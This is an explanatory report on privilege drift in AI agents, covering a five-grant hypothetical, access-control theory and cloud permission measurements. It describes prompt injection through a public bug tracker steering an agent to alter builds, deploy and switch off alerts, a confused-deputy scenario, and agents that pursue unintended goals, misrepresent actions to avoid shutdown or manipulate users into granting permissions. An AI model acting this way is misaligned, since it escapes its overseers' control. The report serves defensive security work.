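# How AI agents accumulate dangerous permissions through small approved grants

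## What privilege drift is and how it could cause serious harm

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages, to reach a goal that somebody has set. The agent needs permissions to act, each of which allows an operation on a resource, such as reading one folder or writing to one code repository. Organisations often add permissions as the work requires them. A grant is a decision to give the agent one or more permissions.

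Privilege drift is the growth of an agent's permissions beyond what its purpose requires, through a series of individually approved grants. In security guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes a version it considers common. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job is only to look things up. The job then expands to fixing what the agent finds, which requires write access, and the team grants broader access than it intended and moves on. Microsoft gives no counts and names no customer, so its account is evidence of what its security staff consider typical but doesn't show how often this happens.

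### How an agent gets its authority

Computer systems identify whoever makes a request by an account. An agent may have its own account or use the account of the person it works for. Administrators can attach permissions to an account one at a time, but large organisations mostly attach roles, which are named sets of permissions that go with a job. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) says that enterprises settled for roles because nobody could reset a human employee's permissions for every task.

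When an agent calls an outside service, it presents an access token, which works much like a key card. The token carries one or more named bundles of permissions, called scopes, which can be very wide. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. With an older type of token and the "repo" scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can open. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

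Agents also gain authority through tools. Many agents find and call tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and the server behind a tool often holds its own credentials. When a team connects the tool, it also gives the agent a way to use those credentials.

Permissions also accumulate through reusable "always allow" rules. A product asks the user to approve an action and offers to remember the answer, so a single click can create a permission that lasts until someone removes it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares agent permissions with those of phone apps and expects that people will likewise tire of prompts and grant too much. A remembered approval can also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*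 (2026) that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision if the system checks permissions only at start-up.

People and ordinary programs also get authority in most of these ways. According to *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026), agents are new in that they choose what to request. Earlier designs assumed that trusted code fixed the set of requests in advance. An agent writes its own plan and revises it during the task, so the people who approve its requests cannot list them beforehand.

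### Least privilege, review and reach

The usual standard for judging permissions is least privilege, one of the design principles for secure systems that *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out. It holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). The main aim was to limit the damage from an accident or error. The principle also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

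Organisations try to stay near that standard with two kinds of review. In per-change review, someone approves or refuses each new grant on its own merits. In periodic access review, someone checks all of an identity's permissions on a schedule and removes those it does not need. NIST, the US standards institute, includes periodic review in its catalogue of security controls because the need for a privilege can change with an organisation's mission, technology and the threats it faces.

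A list of an agent's permissions doesn't show everything the agent can do. An agent's reach is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through the tools, credentials and other agents it can use. Specialists often call this "authority" and keep "permission" for the narrower idea. *Permity* (Nicol, 2026) proposed a single new word for both on a mailing list, and Alan Karp replied with the example of a web server. Only the administrator and the server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page, but any visitor who requests the page sees the contents because the server reads the file and passes them on. Karp added that authority can change while permission stays the same, if the service at the other end starts to behave differently. An agent's reach can therefore grow even when nobody grants it new permissions.

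### Five grants in three months

Suppose a software company assigns a coding agent only to sort the bug reports that customers file on a public issue tracker. Over the next three months, the company's engineers approve five requests to give the agent more permissions.

| Week | What the engineers grant | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read access to the public issue tracker | The agent must read reports to sort them, and anyone on the internet can read them already |
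| 3 | Read access to the private code | Reports reach the right engineer sooner if the agent can find the faulty file, and reading changes nothing |
| 6 | Write access to the build settings | Builds keep failing over outdated components; the agent works out the correction and an engineer copies it in by hand |
| 10 | Use of a deployment credential | Finished corrections wait overnight for someone who can release them |
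| 13 | The right to edit alert rules | Every release sets off false alarms that wake the engineer on call |

Build settings control how the company's machines turn source code into a working product. The deployment credential lets its holder put a new version on the live servers, and the alert rules determine when the monitoring system calls a human.

A careful reviewer could approve every row, but together the permissions give a stranger a way to attack the software through the agent. Anyone can write on the tracker, and the agent reads what they write. Language models take in instructions and information as one stream of text, so the agent may follow an instruction planted in a bug report. This attack is known as prompt injection. An agent that follows the instruction can search the private code for a weakness or a stored password. It can also change the build settings so that the next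 version contains something the stranger chose, without touching the source files that engineers normally check, and then release that version to customers. It can even switch off the alert that would have warned someone.

By week 13, text from strangers can influence a program that can change live systems and silence the alarm. Nobody at the company agreed to this, because nobody was asked to approve it as a whole. The engineers reviewed the five permissions one at a time, but five permissions form 26 combinations of two or more.

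The problem is worse because a permission can indirectly give an agent access that it was never granted. An agent that controls the build settings can decide which commands the build machine runs, and the machine runs them with its own credentials. If those credentials allow the machine to open new cloud accounts, the agent can probably open them too, even though this isn't on its list of permissions.

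The last grant, which covered the alert rules, would have let the agent do much less without the earlier ones. Parkinson and colleagues adopt a rule of thumb called the "Rule of Two", which forbids an agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or send them out within one session. In this case, the tracker supplies untrusted input, the private code is sensitive, and the build settings let the agent change things. Under the rule, the company should have stopped in week 6, when the agent first combined all three, a month before anyone gave it the key to the live servers.

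A periodic access review might well miss the problem. Under the control NIST describes, reviewers check whether the reason for a privilege is still valid, and in week 13 all five reasons are. Microsoft recommends regular access reviews and also tools that analyse permissions together, because several reasonable roles can combine to allow a high-impact chain of actions.

The example also shows that drift is hard to define. The deployment credential is plainly excessive for an agent that sorts bug reports, but this agent now repairs bugs from first report to final release, and for that job the credential is arguably necessary and consistent with least privilege. Wei and Xiong make a similar point about plans. If an agent could draft a report from records inside the company but instead sends them to an outside analysis service, its permissions may fit that plan exactly and still be excessive,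 because the other plan never needed the disclosure. Measuring drift therefore requires a baseline set of permissions to compare against. Somebody has to choose that baseline, and a team that updates it each time the job expands will never find any drift.

### How drift differs from other failures

Privilege drift may involve no flaw that engineers could find and repair, unlike a software exploit, in which an attacker uses a flaw in a program to gain access that nobody granted. The company's records would contain five requests and five approvals, and its systems would be doing what their settings allow.

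One over-broad initial grant can give an agent the same dangerous set of permissions. The GitHub token is an example, and Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of an agent that followed a malicious instruction in a public repository, read its user's private repositories and published them. The incident is good evidence that a stranger's text can turn broad access against its owner, but not evidence of drift, since a single token can supply all of that access. The remedy also differs, because the person who issues such a token sees all the access it grants and can choose a narrower one, whereas each approver in the five-grant example saw only the newest grant.

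Harm can also come from a chain of permitted actions within one task. For example, an agent with permission for every step might open a confidential file, summarise it and email the summary to a customer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) treats this as a basic property of attacks on agents, in which the damage comes from the combination of authorised actions rather than any single one. Such a chain can run in minutes without any change in permissions, whereas drift takes weeks or months and expands the set of permissions that later chains can use.

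Privilege drift can also happen without anyone planning it. In a salami attack, someone deliberately carries out a theft or other harm in slices too small to draw attention, as documented frauds show. The engineers in the example had no such plan, and the agent need not have had one either.

### Three routes from a large total to harm

The simplest way privilege drift can cause harm is through an honest mistake. Suppose the agent picks the wrong version of a component. In week 3, the worst result is a misleading note on a bug report. In week 13, the same mistake leads the agent to build the faulty version and release it to customers. It may also have already relaxed the alert that would have caught the problem, because it mistook the alert for noise. Least privilege was meant to limit this kind of damage, which can occur without an attacker and regardless of what the model is trying to achieve.

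An outsider may instead steer the agent. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that is tricked into using its permissions for someone who has few of their own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action. The agencies invented this scenario to explain the risk, so it is weaker evidence than the GitHub report. In this kind of attack, the combination of permissions matters more than how many the agent has. Letting an agent read untrusted text becomes dangerous when it can also act on the outside world or send data there.

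The remaining route is an agent that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The agencies give the mild example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they force restarts. They also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. Unlike an agent that makes honest mistakes, such an agent may write the permission requests itself, which matters a great deal for per-change review. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) advises developers to allow for the possibility that highly capable systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions. This advice is a precaution and is not accompanied by any observation of an agent doing so over months. If it did happen, a reviewer who judged each request by its stated reason would be relying on the agent's own account of its needs.

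### The permissions that matter most

The number of permissions an agent holds is a poor measure of danger. Read access to a thousand more repositories may be less dangerous than a single permission to decide who else can read them. Catastrophic harm is harm that an organisation cannot undo or that spreads well beyond it. The most important permissions for such harm are those to change permissions or monitoring, deploy code, spend money and obtain computing power.

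The right to change permissions is the most serious of these, since an agent that has it may be able to obtain the others. Parkinson and colleagues suggest illustrative weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or deciding who may do what. The ordering follows classes that GitHub and Amazon's cloud service already use. The right is dangerous even when it covers only other people's access. An agent may be unable to open sensitive data but still have the authority to approve someone else's request to open it. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, calls this gatekeeping, and a conventional review can overlook it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions", which govern what permissions an agent may grant when it delegates work to other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell developers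 to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

Control over monitoring ranks close behind, because people can correct most other errors if they find out in time. The same guidance would keep agents in enclaves with no write access to logs and require a human to approve any request to delete logs. The five-grant agent would defeat the purpose of these restrictions even if it cannot change any logs, because it decides which events a human hears about.

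Code that an agent deploys runs with the permissions of the live system, and it keeps running after someone revokes the credential used to deploy it. With money, an agent can reach services and accounts outside the organisation that no internal list of permissions covers. With computing power, it can run more agents or keep a process going on machines that its operators do not monitor. These points about money and computing power are based on reasoning about what such resources make possible, and how far an agent could get would depend on spending limits and how quickly someone checked the bills.

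This list omits read access, which is a weakness. Parkinson and colleagues deliberately leave confidentiality out of their weights and handle it separately, noting that a disclosure can happen in seconds. For a hospital or a weapons laboratory, read access alone could be the permission that matters most.

### The question for the evidence

To show that reviewing each request separately lets an agent accumulate a dangerous set of permissions that nobody would have approved at once, researchers would have to track its permissions over time and find them growing through successive approvals. A large total alone would not be enough evidence, because it might have come from one broad grant on the first day. Researchers would also have to establish that the people who approved the parts would have refused the whole. That is harder, since some of them might look at all five rows of the table and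 decide that the convenience is worth the risk.

Trajectory-level oversight considers an agent's whole history and current total permissions along with its latest request, rather than judging each request on its own. It has to catch dangerous totals without blocking so much useful work that staff go back to issuing one broad token at the start.

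## What theory says about approving changes one at a time

Separately approved permissions can add up to a total that nobody would accept. Suppose a company is willing to give an agent either permission *a*, which lets it read customer records, or permission *b*, which lets it send email outside the company. The company does not want one agent to hold both, because that agent could email the records to anyone. Permissions that are acceptable apart but unacceptable together are a forbidden combination, and the smallest possible one is a pair.

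### A reviewer who sees only the request

The company's wishes cover four situations.

| The agent already holds | The agent asks for | The company wants the reviewer to |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *a* | Approve |
| Nothing | *b* | Approve |
| *a* | *b* | Refuse |
| *b* | *a* | Refuse |

When an agent asks for *b*, a reviewer who sees only the request cannot tell whether the agent already has *a*, so the answer must be the same in both cases. Approving *b* lets an agent with *a* complete the forbidden pair, while refusing it also turns away an agent that has no other permissions and could have done no harm. Requests for *a* raise the same problem. The reviewer's only consistent policies are to always approve both permissions, which lets the pair through, or to always refuse at least one of them, which blocks harmless work.

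A stated reason for the request helps only if it shows what the agent already holds. The agent may truthfully say in March that it needs the records to remove duplicates, and in June that it needs email to send a newsletter. Inconsistent decisions don't help either. A reviewer who approves half of all requests at random would keep the agent from getting both permissions three times out of four, but would also refuse half of the harmless requests, and an agent that can ask again will eventually get both permissions.

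By the same argument, a reviewer who sees only requests must permanently refuse at least one permission from every larger forbidden combination. In the five-grant example, the company would have had to deny all its agents the issue tracker, the private code or the build settings. The reviewer may have to refuse more permissions when combinations overlap. If no agent may hold more than one of ten permissions, for example, this reviewer can approve only one of the ten and must refuse the other nine to every agent. A reviewer who also sees what each agent holds could give each of ten agents a different permission.

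### Small steps from a moving starting point

A reviewer who sees everything an agent holds may still miss a dangerous buildup by comparing each request with the agent's current permissions instead of its original ones. Suppose a company gives an agent's permissions a total score and approves any request that raises the score by no more than 5%. Thirty requests that each raise it by 5% multiply the score by 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3, and sixty multiply it by almost 19. Each reviewer could correctly report an increase of only 5%. A stricter threshold only delays the growth, since 148 requests at 1% each raise the score more than thirty at 5%.

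Permissions come in whole units, which slows the growth a little. An agent that starts with 20 permissions of equal weight can add one per request until it has 40 and then two per request, so thirty approvals bring it to 60. Real agents would probably gain permissions more slowly, because few requests would use the whole allowance and someone might occasionally remove a permission. The calculation shows that the rule sets no upper limit, but it doesn't predict how fast agents accumulate permissions.

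Comparing the score with a fixed baseline does set a limit. If the score may not exceed one and a half times its starting value, eight full increases bring it to 1.48 times the start, and the reviewer refuses the ninth, which would take it to 1.55. But this limits only the total. An agent could gain both access to the records and permission to send email while staying well within the limit, so the company also needs a rule against forbidden combinations. A ceiling is an enforced rule that no grant may produce a forbidden combination or take the total past a set amount.

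The same two weaknesses affect checks on an agent's actions. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network and gradually lowers the priority of the part reserved for public safety. Each reallocation passes its local check, yet the network eventually misses a mandatory recovery time, with no attacker involved. Lotfi and Karim argue that existing runtime guards mostly judge each action without any memory of earlier ones.

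### Predicting where grants can lead

In the 1970s, computer scientists asked whether a reviewer could tell, before approving a grant, what it might lead to once other people had made further grants. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) thought a protection system should at least let users who are about to give away a right tell whether it could then leak to someone truly unauthorised.

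"Protection in Operating Systems" represents permissions as an access matrix, with a row for every subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for every object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A subject can also be an object, since one program may have rights over another. Commands change the matrix by checking that certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carrying out a fixed series of operations. There are only six kinds of operation, which are entering or deleting a right in a cell, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. For example, a command for sharing files might check that Sam owns a file and then enter "read" in Joe's cell for it.

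The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, run from a given starting matrix, could put a particular right in a cell that lacked it. A "yes" is not always a problem, because any useful system lets people share things. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing the trusted subjects from the matrix before posing the question, so that the answer covers only what the other subjects could do without them.

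No algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. The proof shows that an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves back and forth along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It works as follows:

1. A line of subjects represents the tape. Each subject owns the next one, which fixes their order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the cell's subject has to itself. The machine's current internal state becomes another such right, held by the subject where the machine is now reading.
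3. Each of the machine's possible moves becomes a command. The command checks for the right state and symbol, deletes them, and enters the new symbol and the new state in the proper places.
4. When the machine runs off the end of the used tape, a command creates a new subject to extend the line.

The machine reaches its final state exactly when the corresponding right appears in the matrix. An algorithm for the safety question could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine ever reaches its final state, which was already known to be impossible. The result holds even for one particular set of commands, so writing a separate algorithm for each system would not avoid the problem.

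A program that tries longer and longer sequences of commands will eventually find a leak if there is one, but may search forever if there is none. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes search tools built on this fact, which can prove a system unsafe but cannot in general prove one safe.

The theorem rules out a universal safety checker, but it does not rule out checkers that work on restricted systems. Harrison and colleagues compared it with the problem of deciding whether a programming language's grammar is ambiguous. No algorithm can decide that for every grammar, yet designers write unambiguous grammars by keeping to a restricted kind that they can test.

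### Systems that an algorithm can check

Harrison and colleagues found one such restriction themselves. If each command performs only a single operation, an algorithm can settle the safety question. A command cannot then create a subject and give it rights in the same step, so new subjects are interchangeable and any leak requires at most one of them. This limits the length of the shortest route to a leak. For a system with three kinds of right, four subjects and nine objects in total, their formula gives a limit of about 150 steps. The restriction is too severe for real use, as Harrison and colleagues concede, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

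Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found errors in the 1976 paper, including one in this proof that several security textbooks had copied. They repaired the proof, and the main results stand. The trouble came from the 1976 definition, which counts a right as leaked if it enters a cell that lacked it immediately beforehand, so regaining a lost right counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li argue that the comparison should be with the starting matrix, and that Harrison and colleagues probably meant this. The same choice between the last state and a fixed baseline decides whether thirty small increases get through.

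Limiting the number of subjects and objects also makes the question answerable, because the matrix then has a finite, though enormous, number of possible states. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when no command can create subjects or objects, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

The safety question stays undecidable even when permissions can be added but nothing can be deleted, as in an organisation that never removes old permissions. Bishop reports this result, by Harrison and Ruzzo, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. It holds even if each command checks for no more than two rights, which is enough for a new right to depend on a combination of two existing ones. If each command checks for only one right, an algorithm can decide the question.

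The take-grant model, Bishop's subject, is a more useful case. It represents the system as a graph, with arrows that show who has which rights over whom. Subjects can change the graph in only four ways. A subject with the "take" right over an item can copy any right that the item holds. A subject with the "grant" right over an item can give it any right that the subject holds. Subjects can also create new items and give up rights.

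These rules are narrow enough that checking whether a subject can obtain a right takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects may create any number of new objects. Subjects connected by take or grant arrows form what Bishop calls an island, and if they cooperate, a right held by one can reach all of them, whichever way the arrows point. Certain paths through passive objects act as bridges between islands. A subject can obtain a right if someone holds it and a suitable chain of islands and bridges connects the two. A similar test shows whether someone can steal a right, meaning obtain it without any original holder giving it away.

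The model fits the five-grant example well in one respect, because the agent's control of the build machine is close to a take right. A test of this kind would therefore count the machine's credentials as within the agent's reach. Bishop also gives separate rules for information, which can travel without a transfer of rights. If one subject can read what a second holds, and the second can read a file, the file's contents may reach the first. The model treats every possible flow as one that has happened.

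### Administrators who each hand out some roles

In a large organisation, many administrators may share the work of assigning roles. The rules may let one administrator give a role to anybody who already has two other roles and lacks a third. Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues point out in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* that one administrator's changes can interact with another's in unintended ways, so inspection alone does not reveal everything the rules together allow.

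In *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, Jha, Li and colleagues studied the corresponding safety question, which asks whether a given user can ever obtain a given role if some administrators are trusted to do nothing dangerous. They proved that this too is PSPACE-complete in general. Several restricted versions are easier, though probably still slow to solve in the worst case, and two can be solved quickly, including one that covers the scheme used in Oracle's database products. A company's choice of rules can therefore determine whether anyone can feasibly predict their effects.

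The follow-up paper *Policy analysis for Administrative Role-Based Access Control* (2011) based some of its results on a link with planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a series of actions that leads to a goal. Obtaining a role through a series of assignments is a planning problem. The link suggests that the difficulty of such problems should not reassure an overseer. An agent looking for extra permissions needs to find only one route that works, and the hardest cases may be rare in practice, but an overseer who wants a guarantee has to rule out every route. Harrison and colleagues noticed a similar imbalance in their single-operation systems. Listing the steps of a leak proves that such a system is unsafe, but there is probably not an equally short proof of safety for every safe system.

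### Checking the present instead of predicting the future

An organisation can still enforce a ceiling on permissions, because doing so does not require predicting the future. Tripunitara and Li note that checking whether a subject currently has a right is easy, as it only requires looking in one cell of the matrix. The hard problems all concern states the system might reach later.

Suppose the company lists 1,000 forbidden combinations of at most five permissions each. When an agent requests a new permission, a program needs at most 5,000 lookups to check whether granting it would complete one of them. If the agent starts with an acceptable set and the program refuses every grant that would complete a forbidden combination, no sequence of grants can produce one, so nobody has to work out which sequences are possible.

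The 1976 model cannot directly express a rule of this kind, such as "grant *b* unless the agent has *a*", because its commands can check that a right is present but not that it is absent. A designer would have to record eligibility for *b* as a separate right and delete it when granting *a*. Role systems state such rules explicitly. Jha and colleagues give the example of a bank where nobody may be both a loan officer and a cashier. If Bob is a loan officer, he cannot become a cashier until the administrator in charge of loan officers removes his first role. The system still reviews one change at a time, but it checks the new role against all the roles Bob already has.

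The guarantee depends on knowing the agent's full reach, and its own permissions are only part of that. If one agent has the customer records, another has the email permission, and they can talk to each other, the pair is complete even though neither agent holds both permissions. Parisel accounts for this with an influence graph. The graph can connect two agents if one can write to something the other reads or they can communicate directly, provided the potential effect exceeds a threshold that the organisation chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the permissions of every agent it can reach through these connections. Parisel says that a connection shows exposure, not that one agent can actually command another, so a ceiling on this total would block some harmless grants.

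An overseer sometimes cannot know an agent's exact reach. An agent that can deploy code can do whatever its programs do, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) argues that no finite set of checkable rules can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. The overseer of such an agent has to use a cautious estimate that treats some safe programs as dangerous.

### What a monitor with memory can enforce

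Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that track a program step by step and stop it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has information about what has happened so far, but not about what would happen next. Schneider proved that it can enforce only rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", where every violation occurs at some definite point. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties, but "safety" here has a different meaning from the one in the 1976 safety question.

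One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It moves to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on blocks sending. This is the forbidden pair again, and one bit of memory is enough to enforce the rule. Without that bit, the monitor would have to ban reading, ban sending or allow both.

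A ceiling has the required form because the bad thing is a grant that completes a forbidden combination, which the monitor can detect immediately. Schneider shows how the monitor's memory can hold an access matrix, and treats adding a right as a step that the monitor may block. Several monitors can run side by side and together enforce all their rules, so a company could add new forbidden combinations without rewriting the old ones. Basin and colleagues (2012) include history-dependent access rules among the policies that such monitors can enforce.

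The result holds only if the monitor sees every relevant step, can stop the program, and is outside the program's control. An agent with permission to change permissions or to edit the monitoring system could break the last condition, which is another reason to rank those permissions as the most dangerous. Seeing every step is also difficult. Schneider remarks that a system may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and that the rule works only if its author has identified them all.

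Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts this theory to agents that use tools, whose actions often cannot be undone. Ray proves that a gate that approves or blocks each action before it happens can enforce exactly those safety properties for which it stores enough information to distinguish acceptable histories from unacceptable ones. These properties include a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a rule that the agent sends nothing after its user has withdrawn access. A gate cannot guarantee that every payment will be followed by a confirmation, because it has to let the payment through before the confirmation can happen.

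Some of the old difficulty remains in designing the rules. Ray shows that an algorithm can check certain basic properties of a policy with simple running totals, such as spending caps, but no algorithm can do so for all policies with two counters that can go down as well as up. A gate may also depend on a judgement that software gets wrong, such as whether an email contains personal information. When a gate blocks an agent, the agent may try something else, so records of how agents behaved without the gate may not show how well it will work. The same presumably applies to reviewers, whose refusals influence what an agent asks for next.

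### The Chinese Wall

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) gave a mathematical form to a finance rule under which the companies an analyst may advise depend on the inside knowledge the analyst has already gained. For example, an analyst with inside knowledge of one oil company must not advise its competitor. At the time, the UK Stock Exchange's version of the rule had the force of law.

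The system groups competing companies into classes and records whose files each analyst has opened. A new analyst may open any company's files. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst can still open a bank's, because the bank is in a different class, but can no longer open Oil Company B's. If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, Oil Company A's files would be off limits instead. Brewer and Nash describe this as a combination of free choice and mandatory control.

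They compared it with the Bell-LaPadula model, a military scheme in which fixed labels on people and files determine access. They found that fixed labels could either leave the analyst a free choice or block the forbidden pair, but not both. A reviewer who sees only the request has the same two options.

The Chinese Wall also shows when a ceiling on current permissions is not enough. Brewer and Nash imagine that an employee falls ill and managers want to switch a colleague from one company's files to those of a competitor. Removing the old access before granting the new one would satisfy a rule about current access, but the colleague may already have read the first company's secrets. The system has to keep a record of what people have seen, even after their access ends. An agent that kept notes or copies would present the same problem, so a safe rule would deny email access to any agent that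 has ever read customer records and might still have the data.

Under such rules, a firm that advises five competing companies must employ at least five analysts, and a company with conflicting permissions would similarly need several agents. The company must also prevent information from leaking between those agents. Brewer and Nash describe two analysts, one with access to Oil Company A and the other to Oil Company B, who both work on the same bank. If the first copies Oil Company A's secrets into the bank's files, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore strictly limit writing. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) criticised this limit because it lets a subject write to only one object, and only early on. Kessler proposed letting the conflicts change as information moves, so that the system adds walls where needed. Schneider's theory helps to explain why the original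 limit was so strict. Whether information has leaked depends partly on what could have happened in other runs of the program, which a monitor cannot observe, so it can only enforce a stricter rule that also blocks harmless actions.

### The case for per-change review

Defenders of per-change review can accept all these results. The two-permission argument applies to a reviewer who sees only the request. A reviewer who also sees everything the agent already holds and a list of forbidden combinations can follow all four rows of the table. The bank's system makes this check for every new role. A reviewer who also has a fixed baseline will stop the series of 5% increases. Per-change review is therefore compatible with a firm ceiling, and it can prevent a dangerous grant, whereas a periodic review can only remove it afterwards.

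This defence is sound. The fault lies in what reviewers see and what they compare it with, and changing how often they approve requests would correct neither. An organisation could keep its existing approval process and add to each request the agent's full reach, the baseline and, where information is at stake, a record of what the agent has read. It could also limit accumulation with budgets, which cap the total, or leases, which make grants expire.

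The defence is hard for a human reviewer to carry out. When an agent with 20 permissions requests another, the grant creates 20 new pairs and 1,048,575 new combinations of all sizes. A program can check these against a list of dangerous combinations in an instant, but somebody has to write the list. The theorems assume it already exists, so they don't help with a combination that nobody has recognised as dangerous.

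## What measurements of cloud accounts show about unused permissions

If reviewers compare each request only with an account's current permissions, nothing stops the total from growing. Most data on account permissions comes from cloud computing, where providers record what each account may do and much of what it has done. Specialists call these accounts identities, and those that belong to programs rather than people are workload identities. An agent in the cloud acts through one kind or the other. The measurements below don't separate agents from other users, so they describe the environment agents work in rather than how agents behave.

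### How much identities leave unused

The largest measurements come from Microsoft. Its *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* covers risk assessments of over 150 organisations, where more than 90% of identities were using less than 5% of their permissions. The *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, based on more than 500 assessments, gives the share of permissions in use as 1%. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. The *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* covers 209 million identities in customers' clouds during 2023 and gives the share as 2%. In all three reports, Microsoft classed about half of all permissions as high-risk because misusing them could leak data or disrupt a service.

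These figures do not form a trend. The 2021 figure is a threshold that most identities fell below, while the later ones are percentages that could be either averages across identities or shares of one total. The samples also changed between reports.

Microsoft was selling products to fix the problem it measured. The 2021 report ends with an invitation to try CloudKnox Permissions Management, the 2023 report ends with a trial of Microsoft Entra Permissions Management, and a vice president of security marketing signed the 2024 foreword. Organisations that agree to a permissions assessment may also have worse problems than most. The numbers could still be right, but the 2021 and 2023 reports don't describe their methods in enough detail for an outsider to check them.

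Some of Microsoft's less prominent findings are better evidence of danger. In the 2023 report, over half of identities were "super admins", with access to every permission and every resource. More than 40% of the super admins were programs, and on average they used less than 2% of their permissions. In 2021, more than half of the enterprises had identities that could promote themselves to super admin.

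### What programs need, according to their code

Researchers can also estimate which permissions a program needs by reading its code. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, did this for 789 open-source applications built on AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs short programs called functions on demand. Their tool, PrivLess, traces each function's calls to Amazon's services, looks up the permission each call requires, and compares the result with the permissions the developers declared.

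Of the applications studied, 376, or 47.7%, had excess permissions. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The averages were much further apart, at 683 and 2.4, because of wildcards. A wildcard is a pattern that covers many permissions at once, so a developer who writes "s3:\*" grants every operation in Amazon's file storage service. The 184 applications with wildcards averaged 2,878 permissions each, compared with about 15 for the others. Fewer than a quarter of the applications accounted for 98% of all permissions in the study.

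Yeboah-Duako and Datta's most worrying figure, and their least certain, is that 18.8% of applications had unneeded permissions for privilege escalation, which an attacker could use to obtain further access. But the count printed beside that percentage is 93 applications, which is only 11.8% of 789, and 19 applications did need permissions of this kind. If the count is right, the share with unneeded ones is closer to one in ten. Another 12 applications could interfere with logs or alarms, and none of them needed to. The same kind of permission made the last of the five grants so dangerous.

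To check their estimates, the researchers deployed four of the applications with only the permissions that PrivLess had identified as necessary. This broke one function because the tool had missed a call made through another company's software. The estimates therefore seem roughly right for these four applications. The wider sample is less representative, since it consists of public GitHub projects and may include many demonstrations and templates that no company runs.

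### Why "over-privileged" can mean almost anything

Studies of GitHub show that the measured rate of excess permissions depends heavily on how excess is defined. GitHub can run automated routines, called workflows, that test or publish code when a repository changes. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, collected 447,238 workflows and classed 99.8% as over-privileged. Parkinson and colleagues cite this figure as background to their proposal for limiting agents.

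The 99.8% are workflows whose developers left GitHub's default setting in place. The default gave every workflow permission to read and write, and only 900 workflows specified otherwise. Koishybayev and colleagues did not check which of the others needed to write. Some probably did, because the study chose repositories where GitHub's automation account had already been active, which favoured workflows that make changes. In a later sample, *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows still declared no permissions.

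*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025), since updated with data from October 2026, used a narrower test. A GitHub workflow is made up of jobs, and each job is made up of steps, many of them written by strangers. GitHub gives every step all the permissions of its job. The researchers counted a job as over-privileged if at least one step had a permission that it didn't need but another step did. Of 12,915 jobs from popular repositories, 46.3% were over-privileged. The true share may be higher, because the researchers left out many steps they had no information about.

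The researchers then ran a varied selection of the over-privileged jobs and watched which permissions each step used. Of the 39 jobs that ran successfully, 38 were over-privileged. When they ignored three permissions to read things that anyone can read in a public repository, the number fell to 14.

| Study | Sample | What counted as excess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | Permissions that identities had not used | 99% of permissions |
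| Yeboah-Duako and Datta | 789 applications | Permissions that the code did not appear to need | 47.7% of applications |
| Koishybayev and colleagues | 447,238 workflows | Write access, which nearly all had by default | 99.8% of workflows |
| Moazen and colleagues | 39 jobs | Any permission that some step did not use | 38 jobs |
| Moazen and colleagues | The same 39 jobs | The same, except for three public read permissions | 14 jobs |

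### Why the share used is a poor gauge of danger

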